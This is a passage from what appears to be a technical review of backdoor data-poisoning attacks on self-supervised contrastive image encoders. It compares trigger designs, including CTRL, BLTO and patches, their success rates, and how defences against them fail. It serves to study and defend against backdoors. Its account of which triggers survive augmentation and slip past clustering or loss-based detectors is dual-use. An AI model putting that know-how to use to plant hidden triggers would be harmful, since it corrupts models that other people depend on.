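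$$\text{ER} = \frac{1}{100}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\left[\text{number of the 100 nearest views of } x_* \text{ from the target class}\right]$$

If the encoder ignored the trigger, the ratio should be around 10 per cent, because about a tenth of the 1,000 images come from the target class.

Li and colleagues varied the trigger's strength, using the same strength in the poisoned training images and the test images. As the trigger got stronger, the entanglement ratio rose to 100 per cent and then gradually fell to zero. The attack success rate also rose to 100 per cent and fell to zero, but it fell later. They attribute the delay to the size of the classifier's regions, because triggered images can move some way from the clean target-class images before they cross into another class's region.

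The resemblance between the two curves is unsurprising, because the entanglement ratio is nearly an attack success rate for a different classifier, one that chooses a class by the majority of nearby images. The fall at high trigger strength is more informative. A very strong trigger is presumably easier for the encoder to detect, yet the backdoor disappears, as one would expect if the attack needs the features of the target class as well as the trigger.

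The success rate of a supervised backdoor, by contrast, rose to about 100 per cent and stayed there as the trigger grew stronger. A supervised network can learn from labels to assign triggered images to the target class even if the embeddings of the two are far apart. Li and colleagues illustrated this by adding their trigger to 1 per cent of CIFAR-10, spread over all classes, and training with labels. The attack succeeded every time, although the triggered images and the target class formed separate clusters in a map of the embeddings. In a SimCLR encoder the two overlapped, which also hampers defences that look for a separate cluster of poisoned images.

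The experiment supports the theory qualitatively but cannot confirm the formula, because nobody measured $a$. The trigger's strength in the image is only a proxy for $a$, and the relation between the two may change during training.

### How often CTRL succeeds

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of each training set and trained a small classifier on the encoder's embeddings. They also reran the patch attack of Saha and colleagues at the same rate. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images, including those already in the target class, that the classifier assigned to that class.

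| Dataset | Method | CTRL | Patch attack | No poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 85.3 | 33.2 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 61.9 | 46.2 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 74.9 | 53.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 68.8 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 42.3 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 83.9 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 20.4 | 10.2 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 37.9 | 7.6 | 1.4 |
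| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 39.2 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The attack works on BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negative pairs, so it does not depend on pushing different images apart. SimCLR, which does push them apart, was the hardest to backdoor on ImageNet-100 but the easiest on CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that this does much to protect an encoder.

CTRL's success rate also depends on the network. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it was 79.8 per cent on MobileNet-V2, 54.8 per cent on SqueezeNet and 38.3 per cent on ShuffleNet-V2. The paper describes the attack as insensitive to the encoder model, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 85 to 38 per cent.

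One per cent of the training set is also a large share of a single class when there are a hundred classes. On CIFAR-10, it is 500 images, a tenth of the target class. On CIFAR-100, the same 500 images are the entire class, and on ImageNet-100 the attacker must mark nearly every target image. At a rate of 0.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is 250 images (the paper says 100), the success rate with SimCLR was close to 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, or 50 images, it was 12 per cent.

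None of the results in the table reaches the 99 per cent that the paper's abstract gives for CIFAR-10. That figure depends on making the trigger stronger at test time than in the poisoned images. The results in the table already use twice the training strength. In a separate experiment with SimCLR, the success rate was 36 per cent when the two strengths were equal and 99 per cent when the test trigger was five times as strong. (Another experiment with what seems to be the same equal-strength setting gave 67.3 per cent, so the starting point is uncertain.)

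The derivation suggests why this works. Training determines how closely the trigger's direction matches that of the cats, while the trigger's strength in the test image determines its share, $a$, of that image's embedding. Suppose the trigger and cats have a similarity of 0.76 after training. At $a = 0.3$, a marked lorry has a similarity of 0.23 with cats, and the lorry's share of the embedding is still 0.7, so a classifier will probably get it right. If a stronger trigger raises $a$ to 0.7 at test time, the similarity rises to 0.53 and the lorry's share falls to 0.3. A trigger that is too strong during training can prevent the link with cats from forming, but by test time the link already exists, so strengthening the trigger no longer carries that risk. This doesn't make the poisoned dataset look more suspicious, though the test image may.

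### The comparison with the patch attack

In their introduction, Li and colleagues write that the patch attack succeeds at most 2 per cent of the time on ImageNet-100. Their rerun gave 5.5 to 10.2 per cent, and Saha and colleagues had reported 9 to 29 per cent for the three view-matching methods with half as much poison. The 2 per cent figure may come from the experiment on the full ImageNet, where about 2 per cent of the triggered images were classified as Rottweilers. CTRL still did two to seven times better in the rerun, but the gap is much smaller than the introduction implies. Li and colleagues had shrunk the ImageNet-100 pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, and their encoders reached only 39 to 46 per cent accuracy, so the rerun was not a close copy of the original experiment.

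Two later groups tested both attacks again. Sun and colleagues, who include one of CTRL's designers, used 1 per cent poison and no blur. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, used about 650 poisoned images on ImageNet-100 and about 2,500 on CIFAR-10, and trained with blur unless stated otherwise. The ranges below, in per cent, cover the contrastive methods in each test:

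| Test of CTRL | Blur in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | No | 62–85 | 20–39 |
| Re-test, 2024 | No | 24–35 | 36–47 |
| Re-test, 2025 | Yes | 11–22 | 0.1–4.7 |
| Re-test, 2025 | No | 40–81 | not reported |

In the 2025 re-test on ImageNet-100, the order reversed and the patch outperformed CTRL, succeeding 34 to 70 per cent of the time. CTRL's advantage therefore depends on whether the victim's augmentations leave its pattern intact. Blur does not explain the low CIFAR-10 results of 2024, and their cause remains unclear, though the encoders in that test were more accurate than the original ones (about 90 per cent compared with 80).

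Li and colleagues also conclude that self-supervised and supervised learning are "comparably vulnerable". Their supervised example had triggers on images of all classes, so it relied on false labels, whereas CTRL changes images of the target class only by adding the trigger. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison in 2025 by using the same patch-attack poison for both kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time against the supervised network, compared with 40 to 69 per cent against four contrastive methods. On ImageNet-100, the supervised network was less vulnerable, at 24.8 per cent compared with 34 to 70. These results support the conclusion of comparable vulnerability better than the original experiments do, but they do not show that contrastive training is always easier to attack.

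### Does robustness to perturbations invite backdoors?

Li and colleagues conclude from their mechanism that robustness to adversarial perturbations may conflict with robustness to backdoors. Invariance should make an encoder harder to mislead with adversarial perturbations, but the same invariance links the trigger to the target class.

The derivation, the entanglement measurements and the collapse of CTRL under blur support the second half of this argument. The trade-off as a whole is a conjecture, which Li and colleagues introduce with "We speculate". They did not measure adversarial robustness, or vary an encoder's invariance to see whether the two kinds of robustness move in opposite directions.

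The idea had a precedent in supervised learning. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images perturbed to be as misleading as possible. The researchers put a small sticker on correctly labelled images of the target class. Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 3.9 to 65.4 per cent on ImageNet and from 64.1 to 99.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their explanation, which resembles that of Li and colleagues, is that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that small changes cannot disturb, such as a sticker that always appears with one class. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, which summarises the referees' reports, calls this difference in features a clearer description of the finding than a trade-off.

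Later experiments show that the effect depends on which perturbations the network learns to resist. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small checkerboard trigger on correctly labelled images. When the perturbations changed pixel brightness, stronger training at first made the backdoor more successful, as Weng and colleagues had found, but at a limit of 16 brightness levels the backdoor almost disappeared and accuracy fell to about 70 per cent. Training against perturbations that shifted pixels instead cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 to 3.0 per cent, with an accuracy of 84.2 per cent. For the Hello Kitty pattern blended over the whole image, training against brightness perturbations of just 4 levels cut the success rate from 98.5 to 4.6 per cent. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor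 Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) also used adversarial training to reduce a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to at most 5 per cent.

These results fit a narrower rule than a general trade-off: training a network to ignore certain changes favours triggers that survive those changes and weakens the others. Contrastive augmentation seems to work the same way, since it favours CTRL's pattern when it only crops and recolours images, but destroys the pattern when it also blurs them.

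The first half of the argument, that contrastive encoders resist adversarial perturbations better, is doubtful. Li and colleagues support it partly with two studies. The rotation experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues did not involve matching views, and *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* tested fixed distortions, which it distinguishes from adversarial attacks. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) compared supervised and contrastive networks directly in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* and mostly found the opposite. They trained both kinds on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same augmentations. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, the supervised network classified 18.6 per cent of images correctly and the contrastive one 13.7 per cent. In a similar test on ImageNet, with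 an even smaller limit, the figures were 16.2 per cent for a supervised ResNet-50, 4.4 for SimCLR and 17.3 for BYOL.

Gupta and colleagues argue that SimCLR is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because it pushes apart even images of the same class. The classes spread out, and many images end up so close to a boundary that a tiny change can move them across it. BYOL doesn't push images apart, which would explain why it did as well as the supervised network. If they are right, this vulnerability comes from pushing different images apart, while SimCLR's vulnerability to backdoors comes from pulling two views of the same image together, so the same encoder can have both.

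## 2023 to 2024: how contrastive backdoors differ from supervised ones

Supervised and contrastive training can be about equally vulnerable to backdoors but acquire them in different ways. In their 2023 follow-up to CTRL, presented at USENIX Security in 2024, Li and colleagues attacked both kinds of training with the same triggers and compared what the networks learned. Their experiments test the idea that matching two views ties a trigger to the features of the target class, and the results show why several defences built for supervised networks fail on contrastive ones.

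### The same poison, with and without labels

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with supervised learning and with three contrastive methods, SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. They put a trigger on 1 per cent of the training images, all from the target class (aeroplanes in CIFAR-10). The trigger was either a periodic pattern like CTRL's or a 5-by-5-pixel patch at a random position. The supervised networks also received the images' correct labels. (They tried a third trigger, generated separately for each image, only on supervised networks and with false labels, because it worked poorly with correct ones.)

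The supervised networks were trained for 20 passes through the data and the contrastive ones for 500, so that both would have similar accuracy on clean images. Matching accuracy removes one possible cause of the differences between them, but stopping the supervised training early adds another. The supervised networks reached about 82 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas a fully trained ResNet-18 reaches about 95.

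On CIFAR-10, the periodic trigger succeeded 98.3 per cent of the time with SimCLR, 89.1 with MoCo and 61.5 with BYOL. The two clean-label attacks on supervised networks succeeded 66.7 and 31.5 per cent of the time. On ImageNet-100, the supervised attacks did better, succeeding 84 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with 42 to 48 per cent for the periodic trigger on the contrastive methods.

### How fast the loss falls

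Supervised networks usually learn a backdoor before they learn much else. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two passes through the data. One of the three slower attacks was the most similar of the nine to CTRL because it added a wave pattern to correctly labelled images.

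In supervised training, the matched comparison again showed the loss on poisoned images falling faster than the loss on clean ones with every trigger. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, where the classes are harder to learn. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at a similar pace on all three datasets. The loss on poisoned images was slightly lower on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, but it did not collapse.

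Part of this difference is built into the losses. A supervised loss on ten classes starts at about 2.3 and can fall to zero. With the batch size of 512 and temperature of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used, SimCLR's loss starts at about $\log 1{,}023 = 6.9$. Even if the two views of an image match perfectly and all other views are at right angles to them, it only falls to

$$\log\left(1 + 1{,}022\,e^{-2}\right) \approx 4.9$$

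No image's contrastive loss can reach zero, with or without a trigger. BYOL's loss has no such floor, but it did not collapse early on poisoned images either, so the floor cannot be the whole explanation.

The slow fall is hard to explain if the trigger is simply an easy way to match two views, since an encoder should find an easy solution early. It fits better with the results of Tejankar and colleagues, whose BYOL encoders had almost no backdoor after 20 passes through the training data and acquired one only as their other features improved.

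### Marked aeroplanes and clean ones

As in the CTRL study, maps of the embeddings showed that marked images formed a separate cluster in the supervised network but overlapped with the target class in the contrastive one. This time, however, the supervised network's marked images all showed aeroplanes and had correct labels.

To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues reversed their earlier entanglement ratio by starting from clean images of the target class and counting how many of the nearest neighbours carried the trigger. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31 per cent did, and roughly as many were clean target-class images. In the supervised networks, poisoned images were about as rare among the neighbours as images of any unrelated class.

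An encoder that ignored the trigger completely would also place marked aeroplanes among clean ones, since both are pictures of aeroplanes, so the overlap alone is not evidence of a backdoor. The earlier CTRL measurement is better evidence because it used triggered images from all ten classes and found them near the target class. The supervised result is more surprising than the overlap, because the network separates marked aeroplanes from clean ones even though they have the same subject and label.

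### How much of the picture survives

Li and colleagues next asked how much of an image's content remains in its embedding once the trigger is added. Using 2,000 images, they estimated the mutual information between the embeddings with and without the trigger, a measure of how much can be learned about one embedding from the other.

As the periodic trigger grew stronger, the success rates followed the same curves as in the CTRL study. In the supervised network, the mutual information quickly dropped to its minimum while the attack kept succeeding, so the network was classifying marked images by the trigger alone. With contrastive training, the mutual information declined gradually, and the attack worked best while some of the image content was still present.

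With larger and larger patches, the success of the contrastive attacks also rose and then collapsed. The table shows the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images classified as the target class:

| Width of the square patch, in pixels | SimCLR | BYOL | MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| 15 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

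The success rate for a one-pixel patch shows no effect, since a tenth of the test images show aeroplanes anyway. A rate of zero means that the classifier fails to recognise even real aeroplanes that carry the patch. The encoder has learned to detect the large patch, but it places the marked images away from the target class. With SimCLR this already happens at 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the image, so the patch is unlikely to cause it just by hiding the picture. The individual figures are noisy, however. Elsewhere in the same study, the 5-by-5 patch succeeded 33.2 per cent of the time with SimCLR instead of 57.0.

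This supports the 2022 derivation better than the derivation's own lower bound, which could not show that entanglement falls when the trigger is too strong. Li and colleagues also note that the supervised networks' clean accuracy hardly changed with trigger strength, and conclude that these networks learn the classes only from clean images. That evidence is weak because 99 per cent of the training images were clean, so accuracy would have stayed high either way.

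### Cutting the encoder short

A ResNet-18 processes an image in four stages of two blocks each. Li and colleagues cut a poisoned SimCLR encoder off at several depths and trained a new classifier on the output each time:

| Last block kept | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 2, first block | 64.5 | 15.2 |
| Stage 3, second block | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| Stage 4, first block | 79.3 | 82.3 |
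| Stage 4, second block | 83.1 | 86.4 |

Both columns rise with depth, and Li and colleagues conclude that the encoder extracts the trigger and the picture's content together. But in stage 2, the encoder already separates most images by class, while the backdoor barely exists. Most of the backdoor appears between stage 2 and the start of stage 4, while accuracy improves by only 15 points.

They also did not report cutting a supervised network in the same way, so this result does not show that the two kinds of training differ. Researchers also found the effects of triggers mainly in CLIP's late layers, although captions create its backdoor.

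### Why the picture still matters

Li and colleagues attribute the contrasts to what each kind of training requires the network to learn from a poisoned image. A supervised network only has to predict the label. Once the trigger alone is enough for it to predict "aeroplane" with 99 per cent confidence, the training signal from that image falls to a hundredth of its maximum, so training does little to make the network learn features of the wings or the sky.

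In contrastive training, the encoder learns to link marked images to one another by their trigger and to clean images of the target class by their content. SimCLR has to learn both because the trigger alone cannot identify a view's partner. In a batch of 512 images with 1 per cent poison, about five images are marked, which gives ten views. For each of these views, the trigger matches nine candidates equally well, namely the partner and the eight views of the other four images. An encoder that used only the trigger could therefore give the partner a softmax probability of at most one ninth, so at least eight ninths of the pull towards the partner would remain. To identify the partner, the encoder has to use the picture's content, and many of those features also appear in clean aeroplane images.

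BYOL does not compare an image with other candidates, so this argument does not cover it. Its encoder presumably keeps the content of marked images because it needs the same features for the 99 per cent of images that are clean, but nobody has tested that here.

In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues restored the labels by fine-tuning a backdoored SimCLR encoder together with a classifier. They used 50 clean images per class, plus another 50 images of the target class marked with the trigger. The loss now fell much faster on the marked images than on the clean ones. This fits their explanation, but the encoder had already learned the trigger, which would also make the loss on marked images fall faster.

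CLIP provides another comparison because it uses a contrastive loss but trains on captions. *CleanCLIP* (2023) trained CLIP on 3 million image-caption pairs, 300 of them poisoned with false captions. The similarity between image and caption rose much faster for the poisoned pairs than for the clean ones, so a contrastive loss does not by itself make poisoned images slow to learn. The trigger can be nearly enough for the model to match an image to its caption, just as it can be nearly enough to predict a label in supervised training.

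The model learned poisoned pairs faster, but this did not reliably identify them. From 1.5 million training pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, the researchers flagged the 5,000 with the highest similarity early in training and caught only 368 of the poisoned ones. After they trained the model to unlearn the flagged pairs, the attack still succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time.

### Defences that look for a separate group

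Many defences try to identify poisoned images by how quickly their loss falls or by whether they form a separate cluster. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* uses the loss, pushing it back up whenever it drops below a threshold for an image. The loss on clean images stays near the threshold, but the loss on poisoned images falls so fast that it still ends up below. The method then sets aside the images with the lowest loss and trains the network to unlearn them. For contrastive training, Li and colleagues adjusted the threshold to the range of the contrastive loss.

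SCAn, a statistical method, instead checks whether the embeddings within a class look like a mixture of two groups. The table shows the percentage of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that each method detected. The SCAn results for contrastive training are for SimCLR.

| Detection method | Periodic trigger, supervised | Periodic trigger, contrastive | Patch, supervised | Patch, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
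| Lowest-loss 1% set aside | 92.8 | 2.4 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| Lowest-loss 5% set aside | 99.4 | 39.6 | 99.6 | 24.3 |
| Lowest-loss 20% set aside | 99.8 | 63.6 | 99.8 | 43.6 |
| SCAn, 0.5% false alarms | 63.0 | 28.0 | 51.5 | 28.4 |
| SCAn, 2% false alarms | 68.0 | 28.0 | 85.5 | 76.7 |

At an isolation rate of 1 per cent, the loss-based method found about 464 of the 500 poisoned images in the supervised network but only 12 in the contrastive one, compared with the five expected from random selection.

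At 5 per cent, however, it did eight times better than chance against the periodic trigger. Li and colleagues attribute the higher detection rates mainly to the low poisoning rate, but that can't explain a result so far above random selection. Poisoned images must still have a somewhat lower loss than most clean ones. The signal is too weak to be useful, because 92 per cent of the 2,500 images set aside would be clean and about 300 poisoned ones would remain in the training set.

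The results for SCAn depend heavily on the trigger. With the patch trigger and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, SCAn detected 76.7 per cent of the poison in contrastive training, not far below the 85.5 per cent in supervised training. Li and colleagues had reported 97 per cent for a patch in a supervised network in their CTRL paper, which made the difference between the two kinds of training look larger.

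Activation clustering splits the embeddings of each class into two groups and flags the class that divides most cleanly. The method needs labels, which Li and colleagues supplied for the test. Even then, it failed to flag the target class in the SimCLR encoder, which divided less cleanly than some unpoisoned classes.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. Removing about 240 neurons from the last layer before the classifier eliminated the supervised backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, attack success and accuracy declined together, so eliminating the backdoor required removing almost all the neurons.

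STRIP blends an incoming image with other pictures and flags it if the prediction stays suspiciously stable. With the patch trigger and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 59.8 per cent of triggered images in a supervised network trained on falsely labelled poison, 5.9 per cent when the poison was correctly labelled (clean-label), and 1.5 per cent in the contrastive setting. Almost all of the drop in detection therefore comes from switching to clean-label poisoning rather than from contrastive training.

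Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that would make a model assign every image to a given class, and reports a backdoor when a class scores above 2. The contrastive backdoors scored 0.72 and 1.09. A supervised patch scored 4.57, but the supervised periodic trigger scored 1.47, below the threshold, although the paper counts it as a success for Neural Cleanse.

Supervised training does not guarantee separation either. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that every backdoor defence relies on some assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker who knows that a defence depends on separate clusters can design poison that avoids forming them.

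All the tests in the table used 32-by-32-pixel images and a ResNet-18. Li and colleagues found similar patterns in the loss curves and the overlap on ResNet-50, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, and with the patch trigger. They conclude that the differences do not depend on the architecture or the trigger, but two triggers and four convolutional networks are too few to support that conclusion, and they did not test a vision transformer.

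### The decoupling defence, retested

The first two stages of Huang and colleagues' decoupling defence do not remove contrastive backdoors, despite their claim that self-supervised training "purifies" the encoder even when the dataset contains poison. These stages produce a self-supervised encoder with a classifier on top, which Li and colleagues note is what a contrastive backdoor attacks. The high success rates of Li and colleagues' attacks show that the backdoor survives both stages.

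Li and colleagues tested only the filter that follows, which accepts images the classifier does well on. Marked images of the target class received about the same confidence as clean ones, with less variation, so no threshold could separate them. This is expected because a marked aeroplane labelled "aeroplane" has no false label for the filter to catch. They did not run the last stage, semi-supervised fine-tuning of the whole network, so they did not measure how often the attack would succeed against the complete defence.

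The retest refutes the general claim about purification. An encoder trained without labels can learn a backdoor if the trigger appears only on recognisable images of one class and survives augmentation. The original results still hold for triggers spread across images of all classes.

It remains unclear why the encoder resisted the one clean-label attack in the original study, which used a 2-by-2 square on distorted images. The new attacks changed both the trigger and the images, so they don't show whether the trigger or the distortion was responsible. The trigger's size alone could explain the result, since the table of patch sizes shows that a one-pixel patch on undistorted images created no backdoor, but Li and colleagues did not test a 2-by-2 patch.

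### Close together, but perhaps not among the aeroplanes

Although the triggered images overlapped the target class on the map, they lay much closer to one another in a SimCLR encoder than the images of any clean class did, which made them easy to find. Li and colleagues used a clustering program to remove the densest groups from the training set. With one setting, it removed 96.6 per cent of the poisoned images and 10.2 per cent of the clean ones, and the attack succeeded only 13.3 per cent of the time after retraining. A more cautious setting removed just 0.4 per cent of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, enough for the attack to succeed 43.8 per cent of the time.

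*DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a defence that works during training. It looks for unusually dense groups of embeddings and compares them with ten clean reference images from each class. It then fine-tunes the encoder to spread the suspicious images apart, and continues training without them. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the defence cut CTRL's success rate from 99.0 to 2.0 per cent and reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points.

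Zhu and colleagues found that poisoned images were farther from every class's reference images than clean images in similarly dense groups were. If marked aeroplanes overlapped with clean ones, scattered among them, they should have been close to the aeroplane references. They may instead form a tight clump beside the clean aeroplanes. Such a clump could still supply many of the aeroplanes' nearest neighbours and fall on the aeroplane side of a classifier's boundary.

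## 2024 to 2025: which triggers survive augmentation and what cropping does

Matching two views can tie a trigger to the target class only if the trigger survives cropping, flipping and colour changes. The same training can also make an encoder insensitive to a trigger. For example, if an encoder gives a photograph and its grey copy the same embedding, turning the picture grey cannot work as a trigger.

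### A trigger that is itself an augmentation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, turned this into a theorem. Let $S$ be the set of augmentations that the training program uses. They call an encoder $F$ perfectly trained if all augmented views of an image have the same embedding:

$$F(A_1(x)) = F(A_2(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ and all } A_1, A_2 \in S$$

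According to the theorem, such an encoder cannot hold a backdoor whose trigger $T$ belongs to $S$. Because $T$ is one of the augmentations, it can replace $A_2$, which gives $F(T(x)) = F(A_1(x))$. A lorry with the trigger therefore has the same embedding as every other view of that lorry. The later classifier receives only the embedding, so if it classifies the other views as a lorry, it classifies this one as a lorry too.

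The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and no real encoder satisfies the definition. Once the augmentations include cropping, no useful encoder could. Suppose that some crops are small enough to show only a trigger patch and that others miss the patch. A crop of a marked cat that misses the patch is also a crop of the clean cat. A crop that shows only the patch looks the same whether it comes from a cat or a lorry. Perfect invariance would then require

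$$F(\text{cat}) = F(\text{marked cat}) = F(\text{patch}) = F(\text{marked lorry}) = F(\text{lorry})$$

and the encoder could not tell cats from lorries.

Real training does not go that far, because the poisoned dataset contains marked cats but no marked lorries. Training therefore enforces only the first two equalities, which place the patch's representation among those of the cats. The data do not determine whether a marked lorry belongs with the patch or with the clean lorries. Few real crops show the patch alone, so training pulls the patch towards the cats less strongly than the equations suggest. Crop invariance still helps a patch trigger work, whereas colour invariance blocks a trigger made of colour changes.

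### Faint triggers that work on supervised networks

Several well-known triggers for supervised networks mildly change the whole image. WaNet warps the image slightly, ISSBA hides a different faint pattern in each image, and a third attack applies an Instagram colour filter. All three have high success rates against supervised classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues found them much less effective against self-supervised encoders.

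In their main test, they trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, backdoored them, and fitted classifiers for other datasets, including traffic signs and house numbers. The table shows the attack success rate over six combinations of training set and later task:

| Trigger | Average success (%) | Lowest and highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 10.9 | 5.2, 18.0 |
| CTRL's periodic pattern | 29.3 | 3.3, 98.0 |
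| Instagram filter "Kelvin" | 25.9 | 1.2, 73.0 |
| Instagram filter "Xpro2" | 21.5 | 5.9, 42.4 |
| Visible patch | 96.9 | 96.1, 98.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues' own trigger | 99.1 | 98.0, 99.8 |

WaNet did about as badly as one would expect with no backdoor. ISSBA did no better on an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, averaging 11.0 per cent.

However, Zhang and colleagues attacked these encoders only after training, with methods such as BadEncoder, which retrains a finished encoder to place triggered images near the target class. They attacked the supervised networks with ordinary data poisoning, so the comparison changes the type of attack as well as the type of training. A trigger that is hard to add to a finished encoder may still be easy for a new one to learn. CTRL's pattern had an average success rate of 29 per cent here, but it succeeded 62 to 85 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10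 when Li and colleagues put it in the training data from the start and trained without blur.

The theorem also does not cover WaNet, because none of the listed augmentations warps the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained encoder becomes invariant to more changes than it saw in training, including most faint ones. In support, they show that a classifier on a SimCLR encoder struggled to tell WaNet images from ordinary augmented ones. This shows that the encoder is nearly insensitive to WaNet, but not that training on crops and colours made it so.

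An experiment with their own trigger is better evidence. They designed it to differ from the augmentations in colour while staying hard to see. When they removed the part of the design that keeps the trigger different from the augmentations, the success rate on three tasks fell from 98–99.8 per cent to 52–68 per cent. The difference clearly helped, although the backdoor still worked more than half the time without that part.

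### A patch in the corner

A patch's position can matter as much as its appearance. In their CTRL study, Li and colleagues tested the patch attack of Saha and colleagues with the patch at random positions and with it fixed in the lower right corner. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 33 to 53 per cent of the time with random positions, but only 10.5 to 11.2 per cent with the fixed corner, which is about chance for ten classes. The fixed-corner version was also about at chance on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, at 1.1 to 1.3 per cent.

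They blame random cropping, and counting the possible crop positions supports this explanation. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and a crop of 23 by 23 pixels, about half its area, can lie in 100 different positions. All 100 crops contain a 5-by-5 patch at the centre. Only one contains all of a patch flush with the corner, and 25 contain any part of it. If both crops are this size, 6 per cent of pairs show some of the corner patch in both views, and 38 per cent show it in only one. Pairs that show it in only one view train the encoder to ignore the patch, because the two embeddings match better when they don't depend on it.

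A corner patch works on CLIP. Carlini and Terzis used one, fixed in the upper left, for the backdoor that succeeded about half the time. Image-only methods crop a random piece of the picture and enlarge it. In the settings Zhang and colleagues list, the piece can be as small as 8 per cent of the image for BYOL and 20 per cent for MoCo and SimSiam. CLIP's recipe instead takes a random square from a resized photograph, which probably removes much less.

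CLIP also differs in that it compares the crop with a caption rather than a second crop. If the crop misses the patch, that example is useless to the attacker for one pass, but there is no second view to train the encoder to ignore the patch. Training CLIP with SimCLR's harsher crops would show how much of the contrast between the two methods comes from crop size and how much from the missing second view.

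### Triggers fitted to the victim's training

Besides the push between different images, which loosens the marked images' shared link to the target class, Sun and colleagues blame damage from augmentation for the limited success of fixed triggers. Their own attack, BLTO, uses a trigger that varies from image to image and that they fitted to a simulated victim. It changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned, it did far better than CTRL in the same tests. The ranges, in per cent, cover SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam:

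| Dataset | CTRL | BLTO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24–35 | 85–95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53–86 | 86–92 |
| ImageNet-100 | 36–47 | 96–99.8 |

BLTO also survived the blur that destroys CTRL's pattern, with a success rate of 99.1 per cent on ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues observed that the trigger follows shapes in the picture and resembles the target, looking like tentacles when the target was the nautilus. They suggest that such a trigger is hard to crop out or blur, and that because it varies from image to image, the loss pushes the images carrying it apart less strongly.

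The resemblance allows a less flattering explanation. A trigger that looks like a nautilus to a network may fool an encoder that has no backdoor. In their 2025 re-test of several attacks, Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's trigger worked about 99 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, but that it also worked 80 to 90 per cent of the time on encoders trained without any poison. The poisoning added only 9 to 18 points. On ImageNet-100, with about half as much poison as Sun and colleagues used, the success rate was 32 to 78 per cent, of which the poisoning accounted for 23 to 47 points. (Sun and colleagues give about 10 per cent for a clean encoder on CIFAR-10, which contradicts this if they measured it with the same trigger.)

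BLTO therefore shows that an attacker can find a trigger that survives augmentation. It is weaker evidence that other triggers fail because training spreads the marked images apart, since much of BLTO's success on CIFAR-10 may not come from training on the poison.

### The trigger in one view only

The corner patch suggests that a trigger has to appear in both views. Saha and colleagues tested this directly in the control experiment that made them drop their original explanation. In ordinary training, the program makes both views from the marked picture. In the control, it made one view from the marked picture and the other from the same picture without the trigger. The table gives the average number of false positives for MoCo v2, out of 5,000 triggered test images:

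| Training data | False positives |
|---|---|
| No trigger | 22.8 |
| Marked target images, both views from the marked picture | 461.1 |
| Marked target images, trigger in one view only | 52.0 |
| The same, plus marked images of random classes with the trigger in both views | 46.8 |

When the trigger appeared in just one view, only about 7 per cent of the increase over a clean encoder remained. In terms of Zhang and colleagues' theorem, pasting the patch has become another augmentation that the encoder learns to ignore.

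Saha and colleagues designed the last row to address the objection that an encoder may never learn to detect a trigger that appears in only one view. The extra images, another 0.5 per cent of the dataset, were meant to train the encoder to detect the trigger without linking it to Rottweilers, but it is doubtful that they did. When Saha and colleagues marked ten times as many random images in a separate experiment, only one of five triggers clearly disrupted the encoder. The control therefore shows that the patch attack needs pairs with the trigger in both views, but not whether such pairs are enough.

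### The trigger in one crop and the target in the other

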